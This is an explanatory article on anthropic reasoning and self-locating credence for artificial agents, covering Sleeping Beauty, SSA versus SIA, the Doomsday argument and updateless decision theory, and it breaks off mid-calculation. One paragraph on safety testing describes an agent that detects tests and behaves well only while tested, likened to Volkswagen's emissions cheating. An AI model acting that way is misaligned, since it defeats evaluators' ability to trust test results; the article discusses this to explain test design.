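# Anthropic reasoning, self-locating uncertainty and the caring measure over worlds in the decision theory of artificial agents

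## Self-locating uncertainty and why artificial agents face it

Self-locating uncertainty, sometimes called indexical uncertainty, is uncertainty about which person or copy in a world one is, or what moment it is. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, it can remain when one knows every other fact about the world. Philosophers, game theorists and writers on artificial intelligence study it because it affects what an agent should believe and do when other agents, or the same agent at other times, have the same evidence. It is part of the wider field of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's existence as an observer and one's place among other observers.

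Suppose an engineer runs a program on two machines, A and B. The two instances have the same code, memory and input. The input includes a correct description of the whole building, including the facts that both machines run this program in this state and that the engineer will wipe machine B at midnight. Each instance must choose whether to back up its work. A backup takes one unit of computing time, and the work on B is worth five units. Only the instance on B needs a backup, but neither instance can tell from the description which one it is. More detail about the building would not help, because it would be equally true for both.

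The program could treat its location as one more unknown and give each machine a probability of 1/2. A backup then brings ½ × 5 − 1 = 1.5 units on average. Or it could ignore its location and count the results on both machines. Since both run the same code on the same input, they will make two backups or none, and two backups save five units at a cost of two. The gain is then 3 units, twice the first figure, so on either calculation a backup is worth making if it costs less than 2.5 units. The two calculations lead to the same choice here because the number of instances is fixed. When that number depends on something the program does not know, such as the result of a coin toss, they can lead to different choices, and most of the literature on self-location concerns cases of that kind.

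### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The best-known case has a human subject. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, brought into philosophy, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin fell heads, that is her only awakening. If it fell tails, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget Monday, and they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all of this in advance. Her awakenings feel exactly alike, and nobody tells her what day it is. On waking, what should her credence in heads be? (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

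Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty gave heads that probability on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake, and waking has ruled out neither result of the toss. Thirders, including Elga, answer 1/3, because about a third of all awakenings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, and Beauty has no reason to think that this awakening is special.

On waking, Beauty could be in any of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. Each is an observer-moment, meaning one observer at one time, with everything she experiences and remembers then. Heads and tails correspond to different possible worlds, but Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails belong to the same world, and exactly the same propositions are true in both. If Beauty were told that the coin had landed tails, she would know which world she was in but still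 be unsure of the day. Philosophers describe this kind of uncertainty using centred worlds, a device that Elga takes from David Lewis. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and a marked time. Beauty divides her credence among three centred worlds, one for each situation.

The incubator problem is a variant of Sleeping Beauty without the drug or the calendar. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, imagines an otherwise empty world in which a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one man after tails or two after heads. Each man is alone in a dark room and knows how the machine works. The men have beards of different colours, so they learn something when the lights come on. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, instead has the machine create one person after heads and two after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty, and makes the people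 and their rooms identical. These changes make the two problems easier to compare.

The variant matters because the people in the incubator had no earlier self. On Sunday, Beauty understood the experiment, had a credence of 1/2 in heads and could have made a plan for both days. The halfer can argue that she has learned nothing since then, but can't argue this about the people in the incubator. This leaves a separate question of whether someone's mere existence is evidence that the machine made two people. It is also less clear whether those two people would share interests. Most people care about what happens to them tomorrow, but two strangers in separate rooms may not care about each other, however alike they are. Armstrong doubts that even Beauty's case is simple, since it is not obvious that she would give up a chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday, when the drug will have made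 her forget Monday.

### A coupon and three decision theories

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by adding a bet. At every awakening, somebody offers to sell Beauty a coupon for x pounds that pays 1 pound if the coin fell tails and nothing if it fell heads. What is the highest price she should pay?

The standard tool for such questions is expected utility. One takes the value of each possible outcome of an act, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results and prefers the act with the highest total. For simplicity, let value be proportional to money. Judged ex ante, that is, on Sunday before anything has happened, the sum for a Beauty who will always buy is easy. Heads brings one purchase and a loss of x. Tails brings two purchases and a gain of 2(1 − x). With each result at a probability of 1/2, the expected gain is

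½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − (3/2)x,

which is positive when x is below 2/3. At a price of 60 pence, for example, Beauty can expect to gain 10 pence over the whole experiment.

The sum evaluates a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what the agent will do for each thing it might observe. Game theorists call this a strategy, and they group the situations that a player cannot tell apart into an information set. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines a strategy as assigning one action to each information set. Beauty's awakenings all lie in one information set, so she can plan to buy or plan to refuse, but she could not carry out a plan to buy on Monday and refuse on Tuesday.

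When Beauty wakes, she faces a different calculation from the one she faced on Sunday. She holds a single coupon and doesn't know what day it is. Three decision theories differ on how she should reason about it.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Buying this coupon does not cause Beauty to buy one on the other day, so she considers this coupon alone and buys it if the price is below her current credence in tails.

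Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about the agent's other instances. If Beauty buys now, she has strong evidence that she buys at every awakening. She therefore counts two winning coupons if the coin lands tails, and will pay somewhat more than her credence in tails.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a policy that assigns an act to each possible observation. It picks the policy that is best by the prior weights (the probabilities before it observed anything) and follows it whatever it observes. Beauty therefore repeats Sunday's calculation and buys at any price below 2/3 of a pound, without forming a view about what day it is.

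The choice of theory matters even in the coupon example. A halfer who follows CDT refuses to pay 60 pence for the coupon on waking, although on Sunday she would have wanted her later self to buy it. UDT rules out that conflict, but the figure of 2/3 assumes that a pound on Monday and a pound on Tuesday add up. Armstrong begins his anthropic decision theory by questioning that assumption.

UDT was meant for programs from the start. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. The AI views the universe as a larger program that contains S. It finds every place where the larger program runs S on X, and it picks the output that makes the whole run go best. On this view, the program on machines A and B does not need to find out which instance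 it is, because the output it chooses will appear in both places.

Dai's first version picks an output only for the input that has actually arrived. In some problems agents who reason this way fail to coordinate, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, and Dai changed the theory so that the agent settles its response to every possible input at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later version as a formula. If f is a policy, E a possible history of all the worlds that the agent cares about, M(f, E) the weight of that history given that the agent implements f, and U(E) its value, the agent computes

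EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over every E,

and adopts the policy with the highest result. For Beauty the change makes no difference, because all her awakenings supply the same input.

### Copying, resetting and simulating software

In Elga's story, the drug returns Beauty's beliefs to the state they were in just before she first fell asleep. Such a drug is fanciful for humans, but an engineer can do the same to a program by restoring a saved state. Elga adds that the drug need not exist, since the puzzle arises for anyone who believes the set-up is as described. A program that knows how engineers treat programs could therefore face self-locating uncertainty even if nobody has ever copied or reset it.

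The course slides *Sleeping Beauty*, from Duke University, describe a version of the problem in which a car's software takes Beauty's place. The software takes over when the driver makes a major error, and it keeps no record of having done so. Good drivers make one such error and bad drivers make two, so a good driver corresponds to heads and a bad driver to tails. Each time the software takes over, it cannot tell whether this is the driver's first error or second. If good and bad drivers are equally common, should it assign a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 to this driver being good? The answer could affect how cautiously it hands back control.

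Some designers have reason to make a system forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of safety tests in simulated environments. Such a test is informative only if the agent cannot distinguish it from real use. Otherwise the agent could behave well during the test and differently afterwards, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did when their software detected emissions tests. The agent must also forget earlier simulations, because remembering them could help it work out whether it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times in simulation and once in the world, with the same input each time. The agent may know the full schedule and still not know whether the present run is the real one.

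Privacy is another reason to make an AI agent forget. Tewolde and colleagues describe a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People will hesitate to tell it about an HIV infection unless it deletes what it learns about everyone it turns down. The paper also mentions inventors, who have to reveal an idea to sell it and then risk losing it. An AI agent that inspects the idea for a buyer and then forgets it might ease this problem.

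As Armstrong argues, people did not evolve under conditions that involved duplication, merging or amnesia of this kind, so they should not expect their intuitions about these cases to be reliable. These are ordinary operations for software, and a designer has to decide in advance how the program will reason when they happen.

### Origins

In 1997 the game theorists Piccione and Rubinstein examined decision problems with imperfect recall, in which the agent forgets something it once knew or did. Their central example is an absentminded driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next. On reaching an exit, he seems to have reason to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences have not changed. Their paper also contains a forerunner of Sleeping Beauty, and they argued for each of two answers to it without choosing between them. Elga's 2000 article made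 Sleeping Beauty a standard topic in the theory of belief. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had met such examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In 2002 Bostrom connected the puzzle with cosmology, where a theory may predict a vast number of observers and one has to ask which of them one should expect to be. UDT has a separate origin in the everything-list, a mailing list whose members discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) proposed on the list that the weight of a universe expresses how much one cares about it. In *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, Dai (2006) set out a decision procedure in which the agent starts from "my current observer-moment", finds the mathematical structures that contain it, and considers which of them it cares about. UDT, which dates from 2009, grew out of that procedure.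 Sleeping Beauty is the first item in Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), and in the discussion below it Dai recalls working on such questions in 1997 in relation to human minds, with no interest in AI. Dai has since come to doubt, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, whether UDT is on the right track at all.

### The order of the choices

A designer who wants an agent to hold credences about its own location needs a rule for assigning them. The main candidates are the self-sampling assumption, which leads to the halfer's answer, and the self-indication assumption, which leads to the thirder's. The designer must then pair that rule with a suitable decision theory, because a poor match produces agents that act against the plans they would have made beforehand. Alternatively, the designer can do without such credences and choose a policy directly.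 This requires stating how much the copies value one another's gains and then finding the best policy, which can be hard to compute even when the problem is fully specified.

A policy is only as good as the prior weights used to choose it. An agent with limited powers of reasoning may give weight to worlds that turn out to be logically impossible, and it is unclear whether it should withdraw that weight when it discovers this. If many worlds are real, it is also unclear what the weights measure, since a world that certainly exists is not more or less probable in the usual sense. One proposal is that they are a caring measure, which represents how much the agent cares about what happens in each world. Anyone who accepts this must check that such a measure can be coherently defined and decide how to spread a finite amount of care over infinitely many worlds, whether by a formal standard of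 simplicity or by personal judgement.

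## Choosing a rule for self-locating credence

A rule for self-locating credence divides an agent's credence among the worlds that might be actual, and divides each world's share among the places in it that the agent might occupy. Most writers agree that instances in the same world with the same evidence get equal shares. They disagree about how to divide credence among worlds, and therefore about what an agent may conclude about a coin toss, a theory of the universe or the future of its species just from the fact that it exists and has certain evidence.

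### SSA and SIA as formulas

Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, and n(w) the number of observers in w who have exactly the agent's evidence. Let N(w) be the number of observers in w who belong to the reference class, the set of observers from which the agent regards itself as a random draw. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the agent's credence in w is proportional to

P(w) × n(w) / N(w).

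Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it is proportional to

P(w) × n(w).

In each case the agent divides by the total for all worlds so that its credences sum to one. When one person can occupy several moments that feel the same, as Beauty can, the formulas count observer-moments.

The formula for SIA contains no reference class. In Bostrom's original terms, SIA supplemented SSA by multiplying each world's prior by N(w). *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) shows that when one applies both assumptions, this N(w) cancels the one in the denominator. The choice of class then makes no difference, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had the evidence. Most writers now use "SIA" for the combination.

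If the reference class in Sleeping Beauty is Beauty's awakenings during the experiment, she has the same evidence at every member of the class. Under SSA, the ratio n(w)/N(w) is therefore 1 in both worlds, and her credence in heads stays at the prior of 1/2. Under SIA, tails gets twice the weight of heads because it has two awakenings and heads has one.

| Credence | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
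| Monday after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| It is Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row follows from the first two. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and rescales her remaining credences to sum to 1. Under SSA, she has 1/2 left on heads and 1/4 on tails, which become 2/3 and 1/3. Under SIA, the two remaining credences are equal, so each becomes 1/2.

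### Elga's argument and Lewis's

Elga reaches 1/3 by comparing the three situations in pairs. If Beauty learned on waking that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think either day more likely, since the two awakenings feel alike and belong to the same world. She must therefore also give Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails equal credence before she learns the result.

For the second pair, Elga changes the timing of the toss. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday whatever the result, so they do not need to toss the coin until Monday night, and her credence should not depend on whether they toss it before or after the first awakening. If they toss it afterwards and Beauty learns that it is Monday, the fair coin has not yet been tossed, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Monday with heads and Monday with tails are therefore equally likely too. All three situations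 have the same credence, which must be 1/3.

The conclusion conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what credence she will have tomorrow, and who expects no new information or failure of reason or memory before then, should have that credence today. On Sunday Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads and is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. Elga treats the case as a counterexample to the principle. He argues that her credence changes because the date has become relevant to the outcome of the toss. On waking, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and 1/3 is the average of these, weighted by her credence in each day.

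David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, defended the halfer's view that Beauty should keep Sunday's credence of 1/2 in heads when she wakes. He assumed that only new relevant evidence can change a credence, a premise that *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) calls the Principle of Irrelevant Evidence. Lewis held that waking gives Beauty no such evidence. He agreed with Elga that the two awakenings after tails are equally likely, so each gets a credence of 1/4. He also agreed that Beauty should update in the standard way if she learns that it is Monday, and he accepted that her credence in heads would then be 2/3.

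That figure is hard to accept if the researchers have not yet tossed the coin. Neal calls it ridiculous, since Beauty then knows nothing relevant that distinguishes her from any other well-rested person predicting a fair toss. It also violates the Reflection Principle. Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that if Beauty expects to learn on Monday what day it is, she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will rise to 2/3 however the coin lands. Halfers who reject Elga's answer because it violates Reflection therefore gain little by adopting Lewis's.

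Probability theory does not settle the dispute. In *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Piva and Ruffolo (2024) derive both answers by the same method from different probability spaces. In the halfer's space, only the coin is random, and "Beauty wakes at some point" has probability 1, so learning it does not change her credence in heads. The thirder's space has four equally likely combinations of coin and day. There, "Beauty is awake today" has probability 3/4, and learning it rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday. The two sides disagree over whether Beauty may treat today's date as random.

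### Three further rules

Armstrong describes the debate as a conflict between three intuitions: that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes, that it is 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, and that she should update in the standard way between the two. Elga gives up the first and Lewis the second. Double halfers give up the third, so their credence is 1/2 at both points.

Double-halfers need a reason for not updating in the standard way when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Bostrom argues in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007) that his model only appears to violate the usual rule for conditional probabilities. As Neal explains it, Beauty's reference class changes when she learns the day, so her old conditional credences no longer apply. Mikaël Cozic instead proposes updating by imaging, which moves the weight of an excluded possibility to the nearest remaining one rather than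 spreading it over all of them. The 1/4 on Tuesday after tails then goes to Monday after tails, so heads and tails each stay at 1/2. Zhang objects in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) that imaging is suited to real changes, such as somebody taking balls out of a box, whereas the result of the toss does not change when Beauty learns the day.

The Halfer Rule, named by the philosopher R. Briggs, applies to any case. The agent assigns zero probability to the possible worlds that its evidence excludes, then rescales the others so that they sum to one and keep their ratios. The number of instances in a world does not affect the result. In Sleeping Beauty, neither waking nor learning that it is Monday excludes a world, so the rule gives 1/2 both times and leads to double halfing without any special account of updating.

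Neal's own rule is full non-indexical conditioning. The agent takes everything it remembers and perceives, including trivial details, and conditions on the fact that an observer with exactly those memories and perceptions exists. It ignores the indexical fact that it is that observer. The trivial details matter because they give a world with more observers more chances to contain a match. For example, a fly on Beauty's wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday.

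Suppose that any single awakening has a probability p of producing Beauty's exact present experience, independently of the other. After heads, the probability that someone has this experience is p. After tails it is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². Her credence in heads is then

p / (p + 2p − p²) = 1/(3 − p).

For a human, p is tiny and the answer is almost exactly 1/3. If she learns that it is Monday, there is only one opportunity for a match in either world, so her credence returns to 1/2. Neal shows that the rule agrees with SIA whenever every world under consideration is small enough that a match is unlikely.

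The formula gives a different answer for software. If an engineer restores a program to a saved state and gives it the same input each time, p is 1 and the credence in heads is 1/2. If each run also receives one random bit of input, the credence is 2/5. Perfectly identical awakenings are routine for programs, though Neal regards them as arguably impossible in principle, which is a reasonable position about people. A designer who adopts this rule therefore has to accept that a few bits of noise in the input will change the agent's credence in heads.

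### The Doomsday argument

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Bostrom identifies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) as a premise of the Doomsday argument that also figures in disputes in cosmology and in the theory of games with imperfect recall. The Doomsday argument concludes that humanity is likely to die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. The physicist Brandon Carter originated it, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length.

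Neal considers a case in which there will be either 100 billion humans, because we soon destroy ourselves, or 100 trillion, because we colonise the galaxy. You think these equally likely, and you know that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. In each world exactly one person has your birth rank, so n(w) is 1. If the reference class is all humans, SSA multiplies the prior of the first world by one in 100 billion and that of the second by one in 100 trillion. Your credence that humanity will colonise the galaxy falls from 1/2 to 1/1001, even though you have learned nothing about asteroids, weapons or spaceflight.

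The result depends on who belongs to the class. If the colonists would all have computers in their brains and you decide that such beings do not count, both worlds contain 100 billion members and your credence stays at 1/2. If you instead count every intelligent being, and 10 quadrillion extraterrestrials exist either way, the extra humans barely change the total and your credence is about 0.4975. But the pessimism returns, for intelligent species in general, if you are unsure how long such species usually last. Neal adds that the unit could be an intellectual community instead of a person. A galactic civilisation in close contact might be a single community, while a collapse would produce many, so the argument would then favour colonisation.

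If archaeologists discovered that another 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, you would revise both your own rank and the size of the smaller total, and the odds of reaching the stars would double from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The same reasoning applies to ranks unrelated to time. Neal imagines a villager high in the Himalayas who knows that about 100 people live as high up as she does, and who thinks it equally likely that the world holds a few million people or a few billion. Under SSA she should favour the smaller figure by about a thousand to one.

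Leslie and Carter accept the argument as sound. Bostrom does not regard it as refuted, and he compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, on which reasonable people may also differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while deciding whether to count people with brain implants expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect anyone's forecast of space travel. Neal seems right about the examples above, where only the label changes and every fact about the two futures stays the same.

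Defenders also have a positive argument for SSA. In a big enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, including misleading ones, so the fact that someone has observed something is not evidence for anything. Bostrom argues that we can learn from observation only if each of us reasons as a typical observer. Neal replies that full non-indexical conditioning also lets us learn from observation, as long as the universe does not contain a duplicate of you who differs only in having made a misleading observation. He estimates that a human brain can hold about 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, so the universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see for such a duplicate to be likely.

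SSA gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads only with a reference class that makes her disagree with someone who has the same information, as Neal's case of Beauty and the Prince shows. The Prince sleeps in the same room, and the researchers wake him on both days whatever the coin does, with the same loss of memory. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, his credence in heads should be 1/3, since he had only an even chance of finding her awake after heads and was sure to after tails. Beauty has the same information and can follow his reasoning, but if a halfer includes only her awakenings in the class, her credence stays at 1/2. If Beauty and the Prince both put all their awakenings into one class, they agree on 2/5. If they also include the awakenings of everyone else in the world, they agree on very nearly 1/3.

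### The presumptuous philosopher

The Doomsday argument fails under SIA because one person has your birth rank in either future, so n(w) is 1 for both and the prior doesn't change. In Bostrom's terms, your existence raises the odds of the populous future exactly as much as your early birth rank lowers them.

The drawback of SIA is that it strongly favors populous worlds in every other context, as Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher example illustrates. Suppose two theories of the universe fit the ordinary evidence equally well. In Neal's version, theory A implies about ten trillion intelligent species and theory B about ten. Physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because A is already a trillion times more likely than B.

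Running the experiment would hardly help. Neal puts the chance that an apparently clear scientific result is wrong, through fraud, incompetence or bad luck, at no less than one in a billion. If the physicists reported such a result in favour of B, with only that chance of error, the philosopher's odds in favour of A would fall from a trillion to one to about a thousand to one. For a theory with infinitely many observers, SIA's preference would be infinite, and no finite amount of evidence could overcome it. Full non-indexical conditioning gives the same trillion-to-one odds in the finite case. In the infinite case its preference is very large but finite, because once a universe is almost certain to contain someone with your memories, making it bigger adds almost nothing.

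Neal defends the philosopher when the theories give the universe the same size and differ only in how densely observers fill it. L. S. Marochnik proposed in 1983 that planets like the earth can form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose this zone makes up 1/100 of the galaxy, and compare his theory with one on which such planets form everywhere. Starting from even odds, SIA lowers the odds on Marochnik's theory to 1 to 100, since it allows only a hundredth as many observers. Astronomers then find that the sun lies in the zone. This was certain if Marochnik was right and had a chance of 1 in 100 otherwise, so the odds return to even. SIA looks like the more modest assumption here, since someone who uses SSA without it goes from even odds to 100 to 1 in favour of Marochnik merely because we live in the only zone where his theory allows observers.

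The defence does not extend to theories that differ in the size of the universe. Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows from those, because intuitions about ordinary life may fail in universes of such sizes, so the case is no reason to reject SIA. This reply is weaker because it leaves the difficulty unresolved. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković reject an earlier defence of SIA by the physicist Ken Olum. They also deny that anyone who gives up SIA must accept the Doomsday argument, because they think a developed theory of how observers are selected avoids both. Armstrong asks what the philosopher would do rather than what he should believe.

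Neal's Sailor's Child problem supports the thirder's answer without amnesia or cosmology. A sailor has a partner in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. If it lands tails, he has one with each woman. You are his child, and you know all this but have not seen the book. Your mother had an even chance of having a child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so the probability that you are an only child is 1/3. If you then find that your city comes first in the book, the probability rises to 1/2, just as a thirder's credence in heads does on learning that it is Monday. A halfer can reply that you might never have been born, whereas Beauty was sure to wake. But Neal thinks the Beauties of Monday and Tuesday are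 like two children of the Beauty who went to sleep on Sunday, and that the Tuesday one might never have woken.

### Conitzer's two coins

The Halfer Rule needs no reference class and gives no extra weight to populous worlds, but Conitzer has a counterexample to it that slightly changes the original experiment. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual memory loss in between. On Sunday the researchers toss two fair coins. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins apart. If she wakes and sees heads, what should her credence be that the two coins landed the same way?

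Her credence that the coins match was 1/2 on Sunday, and the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether the other matches it. But under the Halfer Rule, her credence after seeing heads is 1/3. There are four equally likely worlds, HH, HT, TH and TT, and seeing heads rules out only TT. The other three get 1/3 each, and the coins match only in HH. By symmetry, her credence is also 1/3 if she sees tails. So on Sunday she can be certain that she will wake with a credence of 1/3, but she has no reason to adopt that credence yet.

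Conitzer then makes this worse by having the experimenter tell Beauty what day it is, some time after she has seen the coin. If it is Monday, only HH and HT remain, and if it is Tuesday, only HH and TH remain. Either way, her credence in a match rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and she knows in advance that it will. She isn't put to sleep or drugged in between, so lost memory can't explain the change. The Halfer Rule therefore clearly violates the Reflection Principle, even though respecting that principle was one of the main attractions of the halfer's answer.

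Both SSA and SIA give the right answer, 1/2. Beauty sees heads at four awakenings across the four worlds, and two of them are in HH, so SIA gives HH a credence of 2/4. Under SSA, a random awakening shows heads with probability 1 in HH and 1/2 in each of HT and TH, so HH again gets a credence of 1/2.

SSA has trouble with Conitzer's second version, in which the researchers save money by waking Beauty only on days when that day's coin shows heads. Every awakening is now a heads awakening, so the chance of one is 1 in all three worlds, and SSA gives HH a credence of 1/3. SIA still gives 1/2. The user of SSA must explain why Beauty's credence on a heads day should depend on whether she would have been awake on a tails day, even though she could tell at once that today is not a tails day.

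Full non-indexical conditioning gives the right answer for a human Beauty. Her two awakenings always differ in some detail, so HH offers two chances of matching her exact experience, while HT and TH offer one each. A program that starts both days from the same saved state and receives only the result of the toss has no such details. It can condition only on the fact that some run sees heads, which excludes only TT and gives the Halfer Rule's answer of 1/3. So when an agent's copies are exact, Neal's rule has the same defect that Conitzer found in the Halfer Rule.

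### The halfer answer in one world and many

Most published work supports the thirder's answer, but Zhang defends Lewis's version of the halfer's answer in both quantum and ordinary settings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. If the researchers use a quantum coin, heads and tails both happen, and Beauty's credence in heads is her credence that she is in the heads branch. The theory assigns each branch a weight equal to its squared amplitude, and for a fair quantum coin both weights are 1/2. Zhang concludes that Beauty's credence in heads should also be 1/2.

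Hallakoun, Groisman and Vaidman had obtained 1/3 from the same physics. They wrote down a separate quantum state for each day, which gave four combinations of day and result with equal amplitudes, then removed the one in which Beauty sleeps and rescaled the rest. Zhang replies that the amplitudes measure branches, not days within branches, and that they were already normalised. Zhang also endorses an argument by Peter J. Lewis, who replaces the two awakenings after tails with a second quantum toss that wakes Beauty on Monday in one branch and on Tuesday in another. Heads then keeps a weight of 1/2 and the other two awakenings have 1/4 each. Peter Lewis himself thought the argument showed a conflict between many worlds and 1/3, which he took to be the correct answer. In *Reply to Lewis* (2009), David Papineau and Víctor Durà-Vilà argue that one can consistently believe in many worlds and be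 a thirder.

Zhang's point about normalisation is sound, but it fixes only the weight of the tails branch. It leaves open the original question of whether Beauty's credence in tails should equal that weight or be greater because she wakes there twice. A thirder will still multiply the P(w) supplied by the physics by n(w).

For the ordinary coin, Zhang begins with the argument that a third of all awakenings follow heads. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the long-run winnings come from heads, but nobody concludes that heads has a probability of 1/3. Zhang treats a second awakening like a second unit of money, which gives the event more weight without making it more probable. This shows that the frequency of awakenings need not be the right measure, but doesn't rule it out, since Beauty is asking about her present awakening and the gambler faces no such question about his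 own position.

Zhang develops Marc Burock's objection to Elga's second step. In Elga's version, where the coin is tossed late, a Beauty who learns that it is Monday also learns that the coin is still untossed, which is not true in the original story. Zhang therefore moves the toss back to Sunday and calculates that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 after she learns that it is Monday. But the calculation starts from the halfer's credences, 1/2 in heads and Monday and 1/4 in tails and Monday. A thirder starts with equal credences in these two possibilities and gets 1/2. The variant shows that Lewis's halfer position is consistent, but gives a thirder no reason to adopt it.

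Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty is a harder case for halfers. A friend rolls a die on Sunday. If the roll is odd, he will show Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, if she is awake to see it. If it is even, he will reverse the order. When she sees red, she can exclude the world with heads and an even roll. This leaves three equally likely worlds, one of them with heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Seeing blue would also give 1/3, so Titelbaum concludes that her credence should have been 1/3 all along. Zhang replies that this step is invalid because Beauty sees both colours after tails, so red and blue are not mutually exclusive. Each colour has a probability of 3/4, and a credence of 1/2 in heads is consistent with a credence of 1/3 given either colour.

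The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves Beauty in the position that Conitzer objected to. She wakes with her eyes shut and a credence of 1/2, and knows that it will drop to 1/3 when she opens them, whatever colour she sees. Zhang mentions Darren Bradley's proposal for avoiding this, in which the chance of seeing red on the present awakening after tails is only 1/2. SSA treats the case this way, which keeps her credence at 1/2 throughout. Zhang's final argument concerns Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, and depends on which decision theory Beauty uses.

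Three months after Zhang's paper, Ackermans published a new argument against Lewis's position. In it, Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, in which she knows that she is dreaming but not what day it is. She dreams whether or not the researchers are going to wake her, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads is still 1/2. Part of that credence is in the possibility that it is Tuesday after heads, when the researchers don't wake her. Being woken rules out this possibility but none of the tails possibilities, so her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she considers the two days equally likely in the dream and independent of the coin, each of the four combinations of day and coin result starts at 1/4, and her credence in heads after waking is 1/3.

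A halfer can say that a Beauty who dreams faces a different problem from one who does not. Ackermans replies that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who sleeps without dreaming can still work out what she would have believed in a dream. The halfer also cannot easily restrict the norms of rational belief to agents who are awake, since people commonly apply those norms to artificial intelligence and teams of scientists.

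Ackermans also examines Wolfgang Schwarz's 2025 defence of Lewis's view. Schwarz has Beauty choose on Sunday the updating rule that will make her later credences most accurate on average. This method gives 1/2 in his version of the story, in which the drug is used only after tails. Ackermans calculates that it gives 1/3 in Lewis's version and 3/7 in Elga's, although the versions differ only in what Beauty will remember on Wednesday. Averaging only over moments that Beauty cannot tell apart gives 1/2 in all three. But if she also cares about being accurate after she learns that it is Monday, the best credence on waking is about 0.42 by one common measure of accuracy. The argument from dreams does not affect double halfing, whose main difficulties are those Conitzer and Neal describe.

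The table lists each rule and the credence in heads it gives a human Beauty, first when she wakes and then after she learns that it is Monday.

| Rule | Input, besides the prior | Heads | Most damaging case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | A reference class | 1/2, then 2/3, if the class is Beauty's awakenings | The Doomsday argument, where the forecast depends on who counts as human |
| SIA | The number of observers in each world with the agent's evidence | 1/3, then 1/2 | The presumptuous philosopher, who is a trillion times more confident in the populous theory |
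| Halfer Rule | A list of the worlds that the evidence excludes | 1/2, then 1/2 | Conitzer's two coins |
| Double halfing with a changing reference class | A reference class for each state of information | 1/2, then 1/2 | Beauty and the Prince, who disagree although they share all their information |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | The probability, in each world, that someone has all of the agent's memories and perceptions | 1/3, then 1/2 | Conitzer's two coins, when the agent's copies are exact |

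## Matching the credence rule to the decision rule

A credence affects an agent's actions only through a decision rule, and a credence that produces good bets under one rule can produce bad bets under another. A designer therefore has to choose the credence rule and the decision rule together. Armstrong's coupon, which costs x pounds at each awakening and pays 1 pound after tails, illustrates this.

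### Four prices for one coupon

Let q be Beauty's credence in tails when she wakes. If she follows CDT, her expected gain from buying the coupon in front of her is

q(1 − x) − (1 − q)x = q − x.

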